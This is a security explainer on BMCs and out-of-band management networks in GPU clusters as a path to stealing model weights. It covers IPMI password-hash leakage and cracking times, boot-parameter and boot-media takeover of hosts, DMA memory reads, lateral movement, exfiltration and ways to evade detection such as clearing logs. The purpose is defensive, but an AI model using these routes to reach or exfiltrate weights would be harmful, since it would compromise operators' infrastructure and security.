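# Baseboard management controllers and out-of-band networks as attack surface in GPU clusters

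## What a management controller is and where it sits in a GPU cluster

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on a server's main board that manages the server from outside its operating system. It has its own processor, memory and flash storage, and runs its own software, often a version of Linux. Administrators use it to turn the server on and off, read its temperatures and fan speeds, open its console, change its start-up settings and replace its firmware. Firmware is software stored in a device's own flash memory that runs before and beneath the operating system. The BMC does not depend on the host, which is the server's main processors and the operating system running on them.

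A GPU cluster is a large group of servers whose graphics processors (GPUs) train or run an AI model together over fast networks. Nearly every server in a cluster contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), as do many of the devices around the servers, such as network cards, switches and power units. "Management controller" is the general name for all of these controllers. Someone who controls a server's BMC can usually gain control of the server, and an AI company's servers hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Management traffic travels over an out-of-band network, separate from the network that carries the servers' own traffic, so security depends heavily on who can access the out-of-band network.

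### Standby power

A BMC runs whenever the server has mains power, even when the host is off, because it has to be able to turn the host on remotely. NVIDIA's *GB200/GB300 Rack Firmware Update* describes two levels of power in the company's current rack-scale machines. Primary power feeds the CPUs and GPUs, and standby power feeds the BMC and other low-level components. The power button cuts only primary power. Stopping the BMC requires disconnecting mains power or ordering a reset that temporarily interrupts standby power.

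The security researcher HD Moore explains in his August 2026 talk *Lights Out* that the BMC starts when a technician connects the power, then joins the network and accepts logins before any of the host's firmware has run. It keeps accepting logins while the host starts, runs and shuts down. The host's security software does not run on the BMC, because the BMC is a separate computer with its own accounts.

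In a full restart of an NVIDIA GB200 rack, the BMCs start before the servers. The *DGX GB200 User Guide* (NVIDIA, 2025) instructs operators to cut power at the rack's power shelves, wait three to five minutes for the capacitors to drain, and confirm that no BMC responds on the network. Operators then restore power, wait two minutes for the BMCs to start, and confirm that they respond. They power on the servers later, through the BMCs.

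### What one administrator login gives

An administrator login on a BMC gives at least as much control over a server as sitting in front of it. Moore lists access to the server's keyboard, screen and mouse, its serial console, power control, firmware updates, and boot media over virtual USB. With virtual USB, an administrator can attach a disk image from a remote computer as if it were a USB drive plugged into the server, then boot the server from it.

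Vendors advertise this control over the server as the BMC's purpose. On the DGX B300, an eight-GPU server, NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)* describes a web page with one menu for power, remote console, media redirection, user accounts, logs and firmware. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* describes how an administrator can also change the host's BIOS settings and boot order on the same machine. The GB200 guide has commands for creating accounts, clearing the event log and switching off the hardware write protection that guards critical components. It lists Administrator, Operator and ReadOnly roles for BMC accounts, so not every login needs all of these privileges.

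GPU cluster operators can rarely switch off baseboard management controllers (BMCs), because they need them to manage thousands of machines. A server with a crashed operating system no longer accepts an ordinary remote login, so without a BMC somebody would have to walk to the rack with a screen and keyboard. Maintaining firmware is even more work. Base Command Manager, NVIDIA's software for running a cluster, uses the BMCs to check firmware versions, install updates and restart equipment across a whole category of servers with one instruction.

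### IPMI, Redfish, the host interface and the out-of-band network

Administrators and their software communicate with a BMC through two standard protocols, IPMI and Redfish. IPMI, the Intelligent Platform Management Interface, is the older one. Its version 2.0 dates from 2004, and BMCs accept it on port 623. Redfish, from the industry standards body DMTF, is replacing it and runs over HTTPS, normally on port 443. NVIDIA's cluster manager uses Redfish by default, and the GB200 guide recommends disabling IPMI where nobody needs it for remote management. Most equipment still supports both. On the DGX B300 the two protocols share accounts, so an IPMI user with enough privilege can also log in through Redfish, and disabling IPMI does not remove those accounts.

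The BMC can also be reached from inside the server, through the host interface. This term covers any channel through which the host's software exchanges messages with its BMC, such as an older-style system interface on the board or a network connection over an internal USB link. The host interface exists for convenience. An administrator following NVIDIA's B300 instructions, for example, can set the BMC's network address from the Ubuntu command line on the host, without using the BMC's web page. It also means that software on the host can still reach the BMC after the BMC's network cable is unplugged.

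Each BMC normally has its own network port, which connects it to the out-of-band network. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, part of the company's reference design for GB200 clusters, puts the management ports of compute trays, switches, storage, management servers and rack power units on this network, and states that ordinary users have no need to reach them. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* calls for physical isolation of these devices from the system's users, but in *Network Fabrics* the separation is logical. The management switches feed into the same larger switches that carry storage and other Ethernet traffic, and a VXLAN (a virtual network on top of shared equipment) keeps the management traffic apart. The isolation therefore depends partly on how those shared switches are configured.

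The cluster's management servers also connect to the out-of-band network, because they have to send commands to the BMCs. According to NVIDIA's *Understanding Your Grace-Blackwell Systems*, each of these servers needs an interface that connects its operating system directly to the BMCs' network. Each also has its own BMC.

### The controllers in a cluster

In a GB200 rack, each server is a compute tray, a flat unit with two CPUs, four GPUs and one copy of the operating system. The tray has four management controllers, including its BMC, which is the one most people have in mind when they talk about server management.

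One of them is the HGX Management Controller (HMC), which belongs to NVIDIA's GPU board. (The GB200 guide calls it the "Host Management Controller".) NVIDIA packages the HMC's firmware with the GPU and CPU firmware, and the BMC's firmware in a separate bundle. The HMC has no network socket, and administrators send it commands through the address of the tray's BMC. A vulnerability record at the security firm Mondoo describes a flaw that could let a BMC administrator gain administrator rights on the HMC. According to the record, GB200, GB300 and B300 systems have HMCs.

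AMD's counterpart is the Satellite Management Controller on its Instinct MI300X accelerators. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025) covers three flaws in how this controller handles Redfish commands, with consequences ranging from crashed services to deleted files. The fix was new GPU firmware and required no change to the motherboard's BIOS, so an operator who updates only the motherboard will leave this controller unpatched.

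The tray's remaining two controllers sit on its BlueField-3 cards, which connect the tray to the cluster's storage. A BlueField card is a network card with enough computing power to run an operating system, and NVIDIA compares it to a server inside the server. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the card's BMC supports remote power cycling, a serial console, IPMI 2.0 and Redfish, and can load start-up software onto the card. These BMCs connect to the out-of-band network through their own ports.

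In addition to compute trays, the rack has NVLink switch trays, which join its 72 GPUs into one fast network. Each switch tray has a BMC that checks and updates firmware, and runs a separate operating system called NVOS on an ordinary processor. An internal USB connection links the BMC to NVOS. According to NVIDIA's manual for the switch BMC, customers who leave the BMC's network socket empty can still use its functions through NVOS.

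Power equipment has controllers too. Lenovo's *Management options*, for a GB300 rack, lists a power management controller in each power shelf, with a web page, Redfish access, firmware updates and power control. The management switches at the top of the rack run a network operating system, Cumulus Linux in Lenovo's case. They may not have anything a vendor would call a BMC, but an inventory has to include them because the other controllers connect through them.

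Serial console servers are the easiest to overlook. A console server collects the text consoles of many devices into one box and makes them available over the network for use when everything else has failed. NVIDIA's port table for the GB200 rack leaves the switch trays' serial sockets unconnected, so the operator probably added any console server in such a cluster, and no vendor's parts list will include it. Moore's scan of the public internet found 6,345 serial console servers among 126,151 responding hosts, along with 83,659 BMCs, 875 power distribution units and 707 devices that relay a keyboard and screen over the network. The proportions will differ in a private cluster, but data centres use all these types of device.

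### A count for one rack and for 10,000 GPUs

NVIDIA documents the GB200 rack in enough detail to count all its controllers and ports. The counts per device come from the user guide and *Key Components*, and the totals are calculated from those counts.

| Device | Number in rack | Controllers in each | Controllers in rack | Out-of-band ports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute tray | 18 | BMC, HMC, two BlueField BMCs | 72 | 54 |
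| NVLink switch tray | 9 | BMC | 9 | 27 |
| Power shelf | 8 | power management controller | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 35 | | 89 | 89 |

The two totals match by coincidence, because the 18 HMCs have no ports and the nine switch trays have 18 extra ports for NVOS, two on each tray. The port total is at least plausible, since the rack has two management switches and NVIDIA specifies a 48-port model for the out-of-band network, which gives 96 ports. Those two switches also need protecting, which brings the list to 91 devices.

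The number of controllers in a rack varies by product, so a count from one vendor's page may be wrong for another vendor's rack. The GB300 compute tray in NVIDIA's *Appendix B* has one BlueField-3 card, which means 18 fewer controllers per rack. Lenovo's *Rack front view* allows six or eight power shelves.

A cluster of 10,000 GPUs in eight-GPU servers has 1,250 servers. If they are DGX B300s, each has a BMC, an HMC and two BlueField BMCs, so the servers alone contain 5,000 controllers. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* for the B300 shows that three of the four controllers in each server have their own network port, which makes 3,750 ports.

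The servers account for only about half of the network's connections. NVIDIA's *Major Components* lists the parts for a cluster of 256 of these servers, or 2,048 GPUs, including 288 power shelves, 160 rack power units and 66 switches for the out-of-band network alone. It gives the number of copper connections on that network as "15 38", almost certainly a misprint for 1,538. The parts fit that reading fairly well: the servers need 768 connections, the shelves and power units 448 and the storage 130, which leaves 192 for the other switches and the control servers, of which the list has about 150. In proportion, 1,250 servers would need some 7,500 connections. The connected devices would include roughly 1,400 power shelves and 780 rack power units, so counting only the 1,250 server BMCs would leave out most of what is on the network. Real clusters do not grow in exact proportion, and the connection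 total could easily be off by several hundred.

The rack design's compute trays have one controller for every GPU, compared with one for every two GPUs in the eight-GPU servers. At 72 GPUs per rack, 10,000 GPUs require 139 racks, which contain about 12,400 controllers.

### Making the inventory and checking it

The inventory starts with the vendor's hardware guide for each device model, which lists the controllers inside it, and purchase records, which show how many of each model were bought. Multiplying the two for each model and adding the results gives an expected total. This total is useful to have before scanning the network, because a scan alone cannot show what it missed.

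Next, each controller gets its own row, which lists its type, rack and slot, MAC address (the hardware address that identifies a network port), network address, firmware version and the switch port it is cabled to. Controllers without a port, such as the HMC, get a row that names the BMC that connects them to the network. According to NVIDIA's *Manual Addition of GB200/GB300 Rack Entries*, Base Command Manager already stores a network address and a MAC address for each tray's BMC. Administrators can omit the MAC address if they do not have it, so some rows will need filling in.

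A BMC will return the firmware versions of all the components it manages. NVIDIA's sample listing for one GB200 compute tray has 33 entries, including the HMC, which appears as HGX_FW_BMC_0 and which a network scan would miss. The listing does not name the tray's two BlueField BMCs, but a scan would show them because each has a port and an address.

The scan should cover the whole address range of the out-of-band network, including addresses that nobody believes are in use. It should look for more than IPMI, because in Moore's internet scan 40,634 hosts answered IPMI, fewer than half the number of BMCs he identified. NVIDIA publishes the DGX B300 BMC's open ports, which include 443 for the web page and Redfish, 623 for IPMI, 7582 for the remote screen and 5124 for virtual media. A device that answers on those ports is probably a BMC of that model, and a BMC that answers on further ports deserves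 a closer look.

An open port is weak evidence of what is behind it. Certificates, web page titles and product names are better evidence. When Moore searched for a family of serial devices by port number alone, he got 10,400 records, nearly all of them irrelevant. When he also required the product's name in the response, 511 remained.

Devices that answered the scan but are not in the inventory are often console servers, power units or a contractor's forgotten test equipment, and somebody has to find each one. Controllers that are in the inventory but did not answer may be broken, unplugged or on the wrong network. Many BMCs can share the host's network card instead of using their own socket, which puts them behind the same cable, switch port and access rules as the server. Moore notes that an IPMI command switches a BMC from one arrangement to the other, so a correct result last year is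 weak evidence today. Operators therefore have to scan the servers' ordinary networks too, and repeat the scan.

A planned restart is a good time to check which devices in a compute tray can run without the host. During NVIDIA's cold restart, the BMCs start while the compute trays' hosts are still off. Any device inside a tray that responds on the network in those minutes is running without its host. Some of these devices may be BlueField cards, depending on how the vendor powers them. A BMC that responds on the servers' ordinary network during this time is almost certainly using the host's port.

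### Where the weights lie

Training a model means adjusting its weights. The finished weights are the valuable part because anyone with a copy, ordinary software to run it and enough GPUs can use the model without the owner's involvement. They are also small relative to the effort of producing them. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up one terabyte.

The complete copies are on shared storage, a file system that every compute tray can reach over the storage network. During training, the cluster regularly saves the current weights there as checkpoints, so that a crash does not erase weeks of work. Trays also keep copies. The GB200 guide suggests writing frequent, temporary checkpoints to a tray's local drives before moving them to shared storage. Those drives hold about 15 terabytes per tray, enough for several copies of the trillion-weight model. The storage systems that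 NVIDIA certifies for the design also automatically cache data on the tray's flash drives and in the host's memory.

The software that runs a model typically reads the weights from storage into host memory, then copies them to GPU memory, where they stay while the model is in use. A large model does not fit in one GPU, so each GPU holds part of it. In a GB200 rack, a service called IMEX lets GPUs in different trays share memory over NVLink, so in a job that spans trays, one tray can use weights stored in another.

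The host's operating system mounts the shared storage, writes data to the local drives and loads it onto the GPUs. The BMC stores none of this data, but it controls how that operating system starts and from which disk.

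## What control of a BMC gives an attacker

An attacker who controls a server's BMC, whether through a weak password or a flaw in its software, still has to get from the BMC into the host, or read the host's memory from outside it, to obtain the model weights. The weights are on the storage, drives and GPUs that the host uses.

An attacker with an administrator login can use the functions on the BMC's menus. An attacker who can run their own code on the BMC can also use the chip's connections to the host's hardware, including its flash memory and, on some servers, its main memory. Most of the 123 flaws that Moore confirmed in his 2026 research require a valid login. They help an attacker who has one reach the host, move to other machines or keep their access after a restart.

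### NVIDIA's study of AMI's firmware

One of the fullest public accounts of this path is NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*. It describes the work of NVIDIA's Offensive Security Research team on MegaRAC, a BMC firmware package from American Megatrends (AMI) that is common in data centres. Without access to the source code, the team reverse-engineered a firmware image, found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for nine. The team came across the flaws while examining NVIDIA hardware that ran MegaRAC, according to InfoconDB's *Breaking BMC* (2023), a record of the team's August 2023 talk at the DEF CON security conference.

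Some of the flaws exposed logins. The BMC's response times revealed which usernames were valid. A programming interface on the BMC let the team query the database of users. The firmware encrypted the passwords in it but stored the keys beside them, so the team recovered every account. Another interface gave a logged-in user read and write access to the memory of the program that handles IPMI. The team used it to switch on a hidden download feature, then used that feature and another flaw to copy the BMC's own password file. The firmware enabled these interfaces by default.

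One flaw, a memory error in the code that handles login attempts, let the team run its own software on the BMC without logging in. The team reports that this was not difficult, because the firmware lacked protections that are standard on ordinary computers, such as loading programs at unpredictable memory addresses.

AMI issued patches, and NVIDIA published its own vulnerability numbers alongside AMI's so that its customers could act sooner. The patches fix the flaws but don't remove the BMC's control over the host, because administrators need it.

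The team then used the remote console to change the parameters of the host's bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, and got a command shell on the host without a username or password. Secure Boot, which allows only signed software to start, was off on this server. NVIDIA notes that an attacker could have turned it off through the BMC anyway by changing the settings of the host's start-up firmware (UEFI, the successor to the traditional BIOS), unless a password protected those settings.

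The host's disk was not encrypted, so the team could read it. They found leftover firmware update images there and extracted the original BMC firmware from them for further study. If a compute tray saves temporary checkpoints to its local drives, as NVIDIA's GB200 guide suggests, an attacker could copy a model in the same way.

Finally, the team found an interface through which the BMC could read and write the flash chip that stores the host's firmware and settings. The team changed the settings to disable Secure Boot and confirmed that this worked. NVIDIA's account covers the attack only as far as the host and does not mention model weights or GPU memory. The team also had no disk encryption to overcome.

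### Console and boot media

On a well-run host, the remote console shows a login prompt. An attacker without an account on the host can get past it by restarting the host and either editing the boot parameters, as the NVIDIA team did, or booting their own operating system from a disk image attached over virtual USB.

If the attacker edits the boot parameters, the tray starts its own operating system, which already has the settings and credentials for shared storage. An operating system started from boot media has neither, so the attacker has to find them on the tray's local drives, which disk encryption can prevent. However, some storage systems accept any machine with the right network address, and the attacker needs no credentials for those.

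An attacker does not need an administrator's BMC login for this. Moore extracted tables of IPMI commands, and the privilege each command requires, from many vendors' firmware. According to these tables, an Operator account could control the host's power in 24 of 25 products and choose its boot device in 25 of 26. In 19 of 22, the serial console was open to a lower level called Callback. Moore cautions that what a device enforces has to be measured separately. Still, anyone who gives out Operator accounts because they seem harmless should test what those accounts can do.

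On Dell servers, the BMC can also run software on the host by presenting virtual disks to the host's firmware during start-up. The host runs the programs on these disks before the operating system loads. Dell designed the feature for its own maintenance tools, but an attacker who controls the BMC also controls the disks' contents.

A password on the UEFI settings makes all this harder, as does a bootloader password. Secure Boot alone is a partial barrier because, in common Linux installations, it checks signatures on the bootloader and the kernel (the core of the operating system) but not the parameters that the bootloader passes to the kernel. Disk encryption has a similar gap. Many servers keep the disk key in a TPM, a security chip that releases the key only if the start-up matches a recorded state. If that record leaves out the boot parameters, the TPM will release the key even when an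 attacker has changed them.

This route is easy to notice because the host has to restart, which usually interrupts the job if it happens during a large training run. The BMC should also have a record of the login, the power command and the virtual disk. But trays crash often enough that clusters save checkpoints as a precaution, so staff may mistake the restart for a hardware fault. An attacker can also avoid an unexplained restart by changing the boot settings and waiting for planned maintenance. The firmware tables let an Operator account clear the BMC's log, so the log is reliable only if the BMC immediately sends each entry to another machine. The most useful check is to compare every host restart with the BMC logins before it and investigate any restart that neither an administrator nor the cluster's software ordered.

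### Host flash

To write to the host's flash, an attacker needs either code running on the BMC or an exposed interface like the one the NVIDIA team found, but does not need to type anything on the console. A changed setting takes effect at the next boot and survives an operating system reinstall.

Other defences depend on the settings in flash, including Secure Boot and the IOMMU, a unit in the host that limits which parts of main memory each device can access. Many boards let administrators switch off the IOMMU in the firmware settings, and Moore lists such a change among the ways to bypass it.

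A UEFI password may also be weaker protection against a compromised BMC than it appears, because a BMC administrator may be able to clear or replace it. Moore catalogued 1,498 entries, across 19 vendors, for IPMI commands that reach the host in some way. Of these, 405 deal with firmware settings and boot control, including BIOS passwords, boot order and TPM set-up. Another 252 reach the host's processors, memory or firmware directly. The commands vary by vendor, so operators should check whether the password can be cleared or replaced through the BMC on each server model.

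Host software can read whether Secure Boot is on. A daily check across the cluster would have caught the NVIDIA team's change after the next restart, but it would not catch an attacker who had replaced the firmware that reports the setting. Detecting such an attacker requires attestation, in which a device signs a report of the firmware and settings it is running and another party checks the report.

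### Reading the host's memory

Devices such as network cards can use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write a computer's main memory without going through its processor. A BMC with the right connections can use DMA to copy data from a running host without restarting it. According to Moore, the host's operating system cannot detect this access.

Périgaud, Gazet and Czarny (2018), in *Subverting your server through its BMC*, took full control of a host's operating system by accessing its memory through iLO4, the BMC in HP's ProLiant Gen8 and Gen9 servers. The following year, in *Defeating NotPetya from your iLO4*, Czarny, Gazet and colleagues used the same access to undo an attack by NotPetya, malware from 2017 that encrypts the index of a Windows disk and leaves the encryption key in memory. They infected a Windows 10 server, read the key from its memory through a BMC with modified firmware,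 then changed the malware in memory so that it decrypted the disk.

In *Using your BMC as a DMA device*, the security firm Synacktiv connected an iLO4 with modified firmware to an existing tool for memory attacks. Within 2 minutes and 38 seconds, Synacktiv had inserted a module into the kernel of a running Linux host, without knowing beforehand where in memory the kernel was. The setup read memory at only about 1 megabyte per second, so copying a one-terabyte model would take more than 11 days. The firmware was a proof of concept, and Synacktiv invited others to write something faster. The speed hardly matters to an attacker who wants a key of a few dozen bytes, or who puts code in the kernel and uses the host to copy the weights.

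It is less clear which other BMCs can do this, and published claims about Dell's conflict. Moore's slides for the Black Hat conference list host memory access as working on Dell's iDRAC and credit Nicolas Iooss, of the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI. But in *iDRACKAR, integrated Dell Remote Access Controller's Kind Approach to the RAM*, Iooss (2019) reports that he had full control of an iDRAC 8 in a PowerEdge R730 server and found no way to access main memory. He examined the iDRAC's virtual USB devices, its link to the graphics chip, a programmable logic chip and a hidden device on PCIe, the bus that connects the server's main components. When he tried to reactivate the hidden device, the host froze and would not start until he reversed the change.

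In the slides for his talk *iDRACKAR* (2019), Iooss left one possibility open. He thought an attacker could probably send memory requests from a microcontroller that manages part of the PCIe bus, but he had not shown this. He also expected much of his analysis not to apply to iDRAC 9, which has a different kind of processor. Moore's DEF CON slides, also from August 2026, mark only iLO4 as proven in the same comparison. Whether such an attack works on Dell servers is therefore still an open question.

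Supermicro and several other vendors build their BMCs around chips from ASPEED. The DEF CON slides describe access to the host's memory from these chips as work in progress, though "very close" on Supermicro boards. On the AST2500, access is limited to the first 4 gigabytes. On the newer AST2600, Moore reports a way to write to memory but not to read it. That would not help an attacker copy a key, but it could be enough to tamper with running software.

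On ASPEED-based boards, the IOMMU can block this access if the host's firmware and operating system both enable it. An attacker with access to the firmware settings may be able to turn it off, though this requires a restart. On servers that run virtual machines, the hypervisor (the software that runs them) can use the IOMMU to give a virtual machine direct access to a device. Moore warns that the memory mapped for this purpose becomes accessible to the BMC.

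For iLO4, Moore's Black Hat slides say the BMC needs no software on the host, but the DEF CON slides describe access through hpilo, HPE's driver in the host's Linux kernel. If the driver is necessary, blocking it would close this route. Moore recommends blocking it anyway, because the same channel lets software on the host reconfigure the BMC.

Any evidence of a memory read will be on the BMC's side. The iLO4 demonstrations by Czarny and colleagues and by Synacktiv used modified BMC firmware, which an operator can look for. Large outbound transfers from a BMC are also suspicious, since monitoring produces little traffic.

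### From one server to the next

The attacker may control the BMC of a server that doesn't handle weights, such as a test machine or a management server for another part of the building. Soler, Soler and Waisman (2018), in *The Unbearable Lightness of BMC*, found that on most BMC deployments of the time, an attacker with privileged access to a host could take over its BMC without a password, even if the BMC was fully patched. This put the attacker on the out-of-band network, where they could take over any other BMC that had a flaw or a known password, and use it to reach its host.

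In a GPU cluster, an attacker can therefore start from the least protected server on the out-of-band network and work toward a compute tray. Reused passwords make this easier. The NVIDIA team recovered every account on its BMC, so if an operator had used the same accounts everywhere, an attacker could have logged in to all the other BMCs with them.

### From the host to the weights

An attacker with an administrator's shell on a compute tray has the same access as the software that runs there, including to the shared storage that holds complete copies of the model. The attacker can copy them like any other files.

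GPU memory is a harder target than the stored model files. Each GPU holds only part of a large model, so an attacker with one tray would get a fraction of the weights unless the job shared memory between trays. GPU memory becomes the better target if the operator encrypts the stored files and decrypts them only as the GPUs load them.

| Where the weights or keys are | Route from the BMC | What stops it | What would show it | Shown in public |
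|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared storage | Restart the tray with changed boot parameters, then read the mounted files | Bootloader and UEFI passwords; storage that limits each tray to the files of its current job | Unplanned restart; large reads outside a scheduled job | Host shell only, on AMI firmware |
| Tray's local drives | Get a host shell, or start another operating system from boot media | Disk encryption, with the key tied to the full start-up state | Unplanned restart; virtual disk in the BMC's log | Yes, for an unencrypted disk |
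| Host memory | Direct read by the BMC | IOMMU on some boards; memory encryption | Nothing on the host; modified BMC firmware; unusual traffic from the BMC | Yes on HPE iLO4; not on Dell iDRAC 8 |
| GPU memory | Take over the host, then read through the GPU's driver | Confidential computing, which keeps the administrator out of encrypted memory | Signs of the host takeover; an unknown process on the GPU | No |
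| Disk-encryption keys | Direct read of host memory, or let the altered host unlock its own disk | IOMMU on some boards; a TPM record that includes the boot parameters | Same signs as for host memory, or an unplanned restart | In part: a malware's key, on iLO4 |

No published demonstration goes as far as copying a model. For models on shared storage and local drives, that is little reassurance, because the missing step is easy compared with the ones before it and uses only access that every training job on the tray already has. The lack of a demonstration means more for GPU memory. An attacker can reach it through the host's driver, but no published work shows a BMC reading it directly. Moore does describe a management bus, with no authentication, that connects the BMC to GPUs, network cards and power supplies. The bus is worth watching, but the BMC uses it to request descriptions of the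 devices, which is far from reading weights.

### Getting a copy out

An attacker who has found the weights still has to get about a terabyte of data out of the building. The obvious route is the host's own network connection, where the operator probably has firewalls and traffic monitoring.

An attacker who controls both a host and its BMC can use the BMC to bypass controls on the host's network connection. Many servers have an internal network link between the two, and the BMC can also attach a virtual USB disk to the host. The attacker can use either to move files to the BMC, then send them over the out-of-band network. At 1 gigabit per second, a common speed for management ports, a terabyte takes a little over two hours, but the BMC's small processor would probably make the transfer slower.

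A transfer like this should be easy to spot, because BMCs normally exchange short commands, sensor readings and log entries. Firmware updates and operating system images can be large, but they go to the BMC, so it is unusual for a BMC to send out gigabytes unless an administrator is using it to copy files. The switches on the out-of-band network can count this traffic themselves, so a compromised BMC cannot hide it from them.

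### Attacks outside the laboratory

Criminals have used BMCs for years. Moore's history of the subject includes a 2017 flaw in HPE's iLO, which he calls the most exploited iLO bug, and JungleSec, ransomware that attackers installed through BMCs in 2018. In 2021 researchers described iLOBleed, malicious firmware that had been present in HPE BMCs since about 2020 and could wipe the host's disks on command. In June 2025 a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC became the first BMC flaw that the US agency CISA added to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue.

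Network World reports that some of the vulnerable devices Moore found carry a million dollars' worth of GPU hardware and can be reached through a web login with no password.

Neither Moore's history nor the other studies of BMC attacks discussed here include a theft of model weights through a BMC. But a company that lost weights might not know how the thief got in, or might never publish it, so such a theft could be missing from these studies. If the thief had used the BMC to get a host shell, the storage logs would show a compute tray reading the model it was there to run, as it normally does. To connect the theft to the BMC, an investigator would need the BMC's own log and a record of when the host restarted, and would have to think to check them.

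## Passwords and login flaws

An attacker on the out-of-band network can take over a BMC by logging in with a valid username and password or by exploiting a flaw that bypasses the login. IPMI 2.0 makes passwords easier to steal because the BMC sends a value computed from a user's password to anyone who supplies that user's name. An attacker can then test guesses against that value offline.

### Why the BMC replies first

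In an IPMI 2.0 login, the administrator's software proposes which algorithms to use, and the BMC opens a session. The software then sends a username and a random number. The BMC replies with its own random number and a hash, a fixed-length value computed from that user's password, the username, the session numbers and both random numbers. The software does not have to prove that it knows the password until the next message.

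The hash lets the administrator's software check that it has reached the real BMC, since an impostor without the password could not compute it. But the caller already knows everything that goes into the hash except the password. An attacker can end the exchange after receiving the hash, then compute hashes for guessed passwords on their own computers and check whether any match. The BMC takes no part in the guessing, so it can't count the guesses or lock the account. Moore adds that the exchange ends before any session exists, so the BMC has nothing to log.

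The security researcher Dan Farmer published this weakness in 2013, and it is catalogued as CVE-2013-4786. Dell's *Data Domain*, a support note for its backup appliances, attributes the weakness to the IPMI 2.0 specification and states that there is no patch. Dell recommends turning off network access to IPMI.

A vendor could write firmware that withholds the hash, but it would no longer follow the standard, and administrators' software is built to check the hash before continuing. According to Network World's *Out of band, out of mind*, Supermicro tried to stop the leak by adding a special login mode with a hardcoded password, which turned out to let attackers bypass the login.

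The protocol also requires a BMC to store every IPMI password in a form it can recover, because the BMC needs the password itself to compute the hash. This is why NVIDIA's researchers could read the password for every account on the BMC they studied. Well-designed systems keep only a scrambled form of each password, which is enough to check a login and can't be turned back into the original.

Where a vendor stores its password encryption key affects how many passwords an attacker can decrypt by stealing it. Moore found that OpenBMC, an open-source BMC firmware, keeps the key material beside the encrypted passwords on each machine. Supermicro hardcodes one key in its firmware, so anyone with the public firmware image can decrypt a password database exported from any BMC that uses that key. Lenovo stores a separate key for each board in a security chip.

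An attacker needs a valid username to get a useful hash, which NVIDIA confirmed in its tests of AMI's firmware. On many servers the administrator account still has the vendor's default name, so the username is easy to guess.

Farmer published two other login weaknesses in 2013. Cipher suite 0 is an IPMI setting that turns authentication off, so a valid username is enough to log in. Some BMCs accept an empty username. Administrators can switch off both.

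### How many BMCs give out a hash

The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) reports that on 6 May 2026 the Israeli security company Lava found 36,872 hosts on the public internet that answered IPMI, more than 14,000 of them in the United States. Of these, 24,650 returned a password hash before login. Lava judged that it could recover the passwords behind more than 30% of the hashes using public wordlists and predictable factory formats.

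That share includes two groups. On 6,240 BMCs the hash belonged to an empty username with a weak password, and on another 2,340 it belonged to a named account, such as ADMIN or root, whose password appeared in a public wordlist. Together they make up 35% of the BMCs that returned a hash, which fits Lava's "more than 30%". Moore warns that a BMC may accept a login with an empty username and then give it no privileges, so the 2,340 named accounts are the safer figure for BMCs that an attacker could have taken over with a wordlist.

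Moore's own scan in 2026 found nearly the same number of leaking hosts, 24,129 out of 40,634 that answered IPMI. Both studies relied on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, so they are not fully independent. Moore cites a 2013 census by Bonkoski, Bielawski and Halderman that found about 100,000 exposed controllers. Fewer BMCs face the internet now, although the methods differed too much for an exact comparison.

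About a third of the hosts in Lava's scan returned no hash. Some firmware rejects usernames that don't exist, so some of those hosts may be BMCs whose administrators had chosen less obvious usernames.

The most worrying results for GPU clusters concern factory passwords. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* explains that Supermicro used to ship every server with the same password, but changed this to comply with a California law, SB-327. Each server now has its own password on a chassis sticker, but the username is still ADMIN. Supermicro's specification describes the password as "exactly 10 uppercase alphabetic letters".

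Lava tested two BMCs at neighbouring addresses belonging to an American company that rents out whole GPU servers and publishes a policy allowing such tests. Both were on current Supermicro boards, and Lava recovered a factory-format password from each. The researchers did not log in. They reported the finding the same day, and the provider closed the exposure.

Lava also found one HPE login page with a ransom note in its notice panel. The note claimed that the server's data had been encrypted and demanded 0.3 bitcoin. It shows that someone was able to edit the page, though nobody has confirmed the encryption. Techzine reports that Lava does not treat this as proof of large-scale exploitation.

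### How long a password has to be

There are 26^10, or about 1.4 × 10^14, possible passwords of ten capital letters. Lava estimates that eight GPUs could try them all in an hour, or about 39 billion guesses a second and nearly 5 billion per GPU. On average, they would find the right password after 30 minutes.

The table applies Lava's rate to longer passwords. "Letters and digits" means uppercase letters, lowercase letters and digits, 62 characters in all. The last column is for an attacker with 10,000 GPUs, because someone who wants model weights may well have their own cluster.

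| Random password | Possible passwords | Eight GPUs | 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 capital letters | 1.4 × 10^14 | 1 hour | 3 seconds |
| 10 letters and digits | 8.4 × 10^17 | 8 months | 5 hours |
| 16 capital letters | 4.4 × 10^22 | 35,000 years | 28 years |
| 16 letters and digits | 4.8 × 10^28 | 39 billion years | 31 million years |
| 20 capital letters | 2.0 × 10^28 | 16 billion years | 13 million years |
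| 20 letters and digits | 7.0 × 10^35 | 6 × 10^17 years | 5 × 10^14 years |

A password of 16 random capital letters is enough against a criminal with one server, but 100,000 GPUs could try every combination in less than three years and would find the password in half that time on average. Sixteen random letters and digits are enough against any attacker. IPMI 2.0 accepts up to 20 characters, and using all 20 takes no extra effort if software generates and stores the passwords. These estimates don't apply to passwords that people make up, because attackers try words, names, dates and their variations first.

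The rate in the table is approximate. In Lava's laboratory, eight GPUs recovered an eight-character HPE factory password in 32 seconds. If that time covered a full search, the GPUs ran at 1.4 to 2.3 times the table's rate, depending on which characters HPE uses. A difference of that size doesn't matter for the last three rows.

The rate also depends on the BMC's hash algorithm. Lava's figure is for HMAC-SHA1, and 99.5% of the 150,081 hashes that Moore collected inside company networks were of that type. Moore's team has also added GPU support for the newer SHA-256 version to John the Ripper, a free password-guessing program, so a BMC that uses SHA-256 still needs a long password.

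Each BMC mixes its own random numbers into the hash, so an attacker has to search for each server's password separately. If the 1,250 servers of a 10,000-GPU cluster have Supermicro factory passwords, a full search for all of them on eight GPUs would take 52 days. But the attacker needs only one password to get started, and can find it in an hour. If all the servers share a password, finding it once gives access to all of them. An attacker can also collect hashes now and crack them later, and the results will work until somebody changes the passwords.

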